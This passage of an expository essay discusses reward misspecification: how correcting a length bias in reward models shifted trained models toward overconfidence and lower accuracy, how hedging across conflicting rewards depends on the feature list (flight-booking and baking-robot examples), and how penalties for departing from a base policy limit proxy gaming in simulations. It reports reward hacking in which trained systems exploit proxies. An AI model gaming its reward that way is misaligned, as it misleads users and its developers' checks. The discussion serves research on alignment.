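Liu, Bo and colleagues tested their edited models on fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a language model on the new scores, so their tests leave out the stage at which a correction can go wrong. Suppose a system can choose any point in a disk of radius 1, where the two coordinates are the length of its answers and how confident they sound, and the designer cares about neither. If the proxy is 3 × length + confidence, the system settles at a length of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.32. If the designer removes length from the proxy, the system moves to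 a length of 0 and a confidence of 1, so confidence roughly triples even though its weight hasn't changed.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced something similar in a real model. They trained a small language model on a leading reward model's scores and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) in an answer. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of whether it was right. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

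Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a designer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the correction a success and missed the harm it did through confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The penalty may also have acted on confidence more directly, since phrases like "I'm not sure, but" add tokens.

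They then tested published corrections on five reward models. One correction estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the trend. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but a system choosing an answer compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On math problems, all five favored longer answers after the correction.

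Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected reward models to select the best of several answers. On the general instructions, the selected answers got better for two models and worse for two. On the math problems, one model's accuracy dropped by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues' method did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better test set would not solve this. They use the term *audit distribution* for the fixed collection of answers on which a developer checks a correction. They construct four cases with the same proxy, correction, true reward and audit data, but training has a different result in each. The first improves the true reward without shifting another spurious feature, and the second improves it but does shift one. The third shifts another spurious feature without improving the true reward, and the fourth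 lowers the true reward with no such shift. Every score a developer could calculate from the audit data is identical in all four cases, even if she knows the true reward of every answer in the data.

The cases differ only in the *reference policy*, the model from which training starts. In the usual setup, training multiplies the reference policy's probability of giving each answer by exp(score/β), where β controls how far the model may move, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the reference policy tends to give. A length penalty will make the model more overconfident if the reference policy's short answers tend to be overconfident, but may do no harm if they tend to be careful. A fixed set of answers from other models contains no information about which tendency the reference policy has.

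Data from the trained policies does distinguish the cases. The developer trains once with the original proxy and once with the corrected one, then compares the averages of the true reward and of each spurious feature. This second theorem is close to true by definition, because those averages define the four outcomes, but it still shows developers what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all the measurements needed. They recommend testing a correction from at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.

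This check also depends on how the features are listed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that it can rule out substitution only among the features the developer measures. Its result can also change with the choice of basis. Suppose length falls and confidence stays the same. A developer who lists length and confidence finds no shift in any other feature, but if she lists length and the sum of length and confidence, she finds that the sum has shifted. Only the change in true reward is the same under both lists, and to measure it she needs the judgments she was trying to use sparingly.

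### Hedging and the flight that disappears

If the designer has two candidate rewards and no way to choose between them, she can have the system treat both as possibly correct. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study how to turn two conflicting rewards into a range of possible rewards. They base one of their requirements on the assumption that each weight had its own chance of being corrupted. At least one of the two weights for any given feature is then probably right, so the range should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other.

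In another of their examples, an assistant books a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour. She usually chose cheap flights in the past, which suggests −9 and −1. Taking one weight from each source gives two more rewards, (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), which rank the flights in the same order as each other.

| Flight | Weights (−1, −9) | Weights (−9, −1) | Weights (−1, −1) |
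|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −10 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−7** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −8 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −10 |

The mixtures keep the sensible compromise, $2 and five hours, on the list of flights that Alice might want.

Each flight can also be described by the sum of its cost and hours and by the difference, cost minus hours. The same two rewards then have weights of (−5, 4) and (−5, −4). Both give the sum the same weight, so taking each weight from one source or the other produces only the original two rewards. The $2 flight is no longer the best choice under any possible reward, so the assistant has no reason to ask Alice about it, even though the flights and the evidence about her haven't changed. The hedge was meant to protect her against errors in the weights, but it covers only errors that affect one feature at a time, and the feature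 list determines which errors those are.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced the flights to illustrate another requirement, that every trade-off between the two sources' trade-offs stay possible. Which trade-offs lie between them also depends on how the analyst writes the ratio. If she divides the weight on the difference by the weight on the sum, the two sources give −0.8 and 0.8, and the values between them include 0, which is equal weight on cost and hours. If she divides the other way, they give −1.25 and 1.25. The value 0 is then a reward based on the difference alone, and one version of that reward is higher when flights cost more.

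Blending the whole rewards avoids the problem, because a weighted average of two functions is the same however the features are listed. The $2 flight scores highest under an even blend, which has weights of (−5, −5) on cost and hours, while the $6 flight scores highest under weights of (−4, −6). But blending can leave out rewards that independent errors would produce. If the sources give weights of (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), no blend of them equals (0, 0, 1).

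Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that blends behavior instead of weights. It simulates what a system would do under each reward, combines the runs in a random proportion, and infers a single reward that explains the whole set. They prove that when a system follows the inferred reward, its *feature expectations* (the average total of each feature) lie on a straight line between those of the two original behaviors. A change of basis keeps straight lines straight, so this guarantee doesn't depend on how the features are listed. The guarantee also implies that the system's expected true reward is at least as high as it would be under the worse of the two original rewards.

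Even with the guarantee, the system doesn't choose the compromise flight. Alice's two rewards lead to the $9 flight, which takes one hour, and the $1 flight, which takes nine. An even mixture of the two averages $5 and five hours. Cost and duration add up to 10 for both flights but to 7 for the compromise, so the compromise isn't on the line between them. The inferred reward has to make both extremes more attractive than the compromise, which requires positive weights on cost and hours. A system following that reward would book a $20 flight that takes 20 hours if one were offered. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces the right behavior in one environment may fail in another, and this is an extreme case.

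A system that considers more rewards possible acts more cautiously. In one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tests, a robot has flour that it can turn into pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward gives 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Mixing the weights feature by feature allows a reward for pasta alone, so the robot leaves the flour untouched. With the behavior-based method, only cake and toast remain possible, so the robot makes dough. Which method is better depends on whether the two sources' shared preference for something other than pasta can be trusted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also offer a version of the behavior-based method that starts from the feature-by-feature mixtures. This version regains the robustness but again depends on how the features are listed.

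The traffic and COVID systems that Liu and colleagues trained with the proxy's features did worse once the true reward included commute time or political cost. A hedge's dependence on its feature list explains this result too.

### Staying close to acceptable behavior

Liu and colleagues' main method guards against the worst case among all rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, whatever features those rewards use. They found that this amounts to maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for visiting situations at different rates from a reference policy. Covering all these rewards removes the need for a feature list, but it also means favoring policies that stay close to known behavior.

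Laidlaw and colleagues had reached a similar rule from the other direction. Their system maximizes

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²,

where J is the average proxy reward of policy π and χ² is the divergence between its visits and those of the base policy. They set λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy and r is its correlation there with the true reward. The rule asks for no diagnosis. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.7, the penalty is the same whether the remaining error comes from a wrong weight or a missing feature.

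To guarantee an improvement in true reward, the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, has to exceed √(1 − r²) times √χ², where r is the correlation between the two rewards and χ² measures the amount of change. The largest possible gain for a given amount of change is √χ². With r = 0.9, the system needs 44 percent of that gain. With r = 0.3, it needs 95 percent, so almost everything it changes has to raise the proxy.

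The result also depends on which differences from the base policy are penalized. Developers of language models usually penalize differences in how likely the model is to take each action. For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, each answer is an action, and this penalty is equivalent to comparing visits. In longer tasks, small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took similar actions to the base policy but moved the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in visits improved on the base policy in that simulation, but penalizing differences in action didn't.

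The next table gives the true reward under the base policy, under the best penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and after training on the true reward. The last column is the share of the possible improvement that the penalized system achieved.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,150 | −930 | 84% |
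| COVID | −12.3 | −10.2 | −2.7 | 21% |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −47,600 | −43,400 | 86% |

Without a penalty, training on the same proxies had left all three far below the base policy, so the repair works. The figures somewhat overstate how well, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer who needs this repair doesn't have. Liu and colleagues point this out, and chose their own settings by the worst-case reward instead.

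Liu and colleagues also found that systems trained with the original method sometimes entered situations that the base policy never enters, which voids the guarantee. The method uses a second neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network had not been trained long enough to recognize the unfamiliar ones. Training it longer made the systems enter these situations much less often.

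The drawback of staying close to the base policy is clearest in the COVID simulation, where the system gained only about a fifth of what was possible. The penalty depends on how much the system's behavior differs from the base policy, so it discourages a much better response to the epidemic as strongly as a much worse one. The proxy in that simulation leaves out political cost. Measuring it would raise the score from −10.2 to roughly −2.7, and a designer can use that difference to judge whether the correction is worth the extra work.
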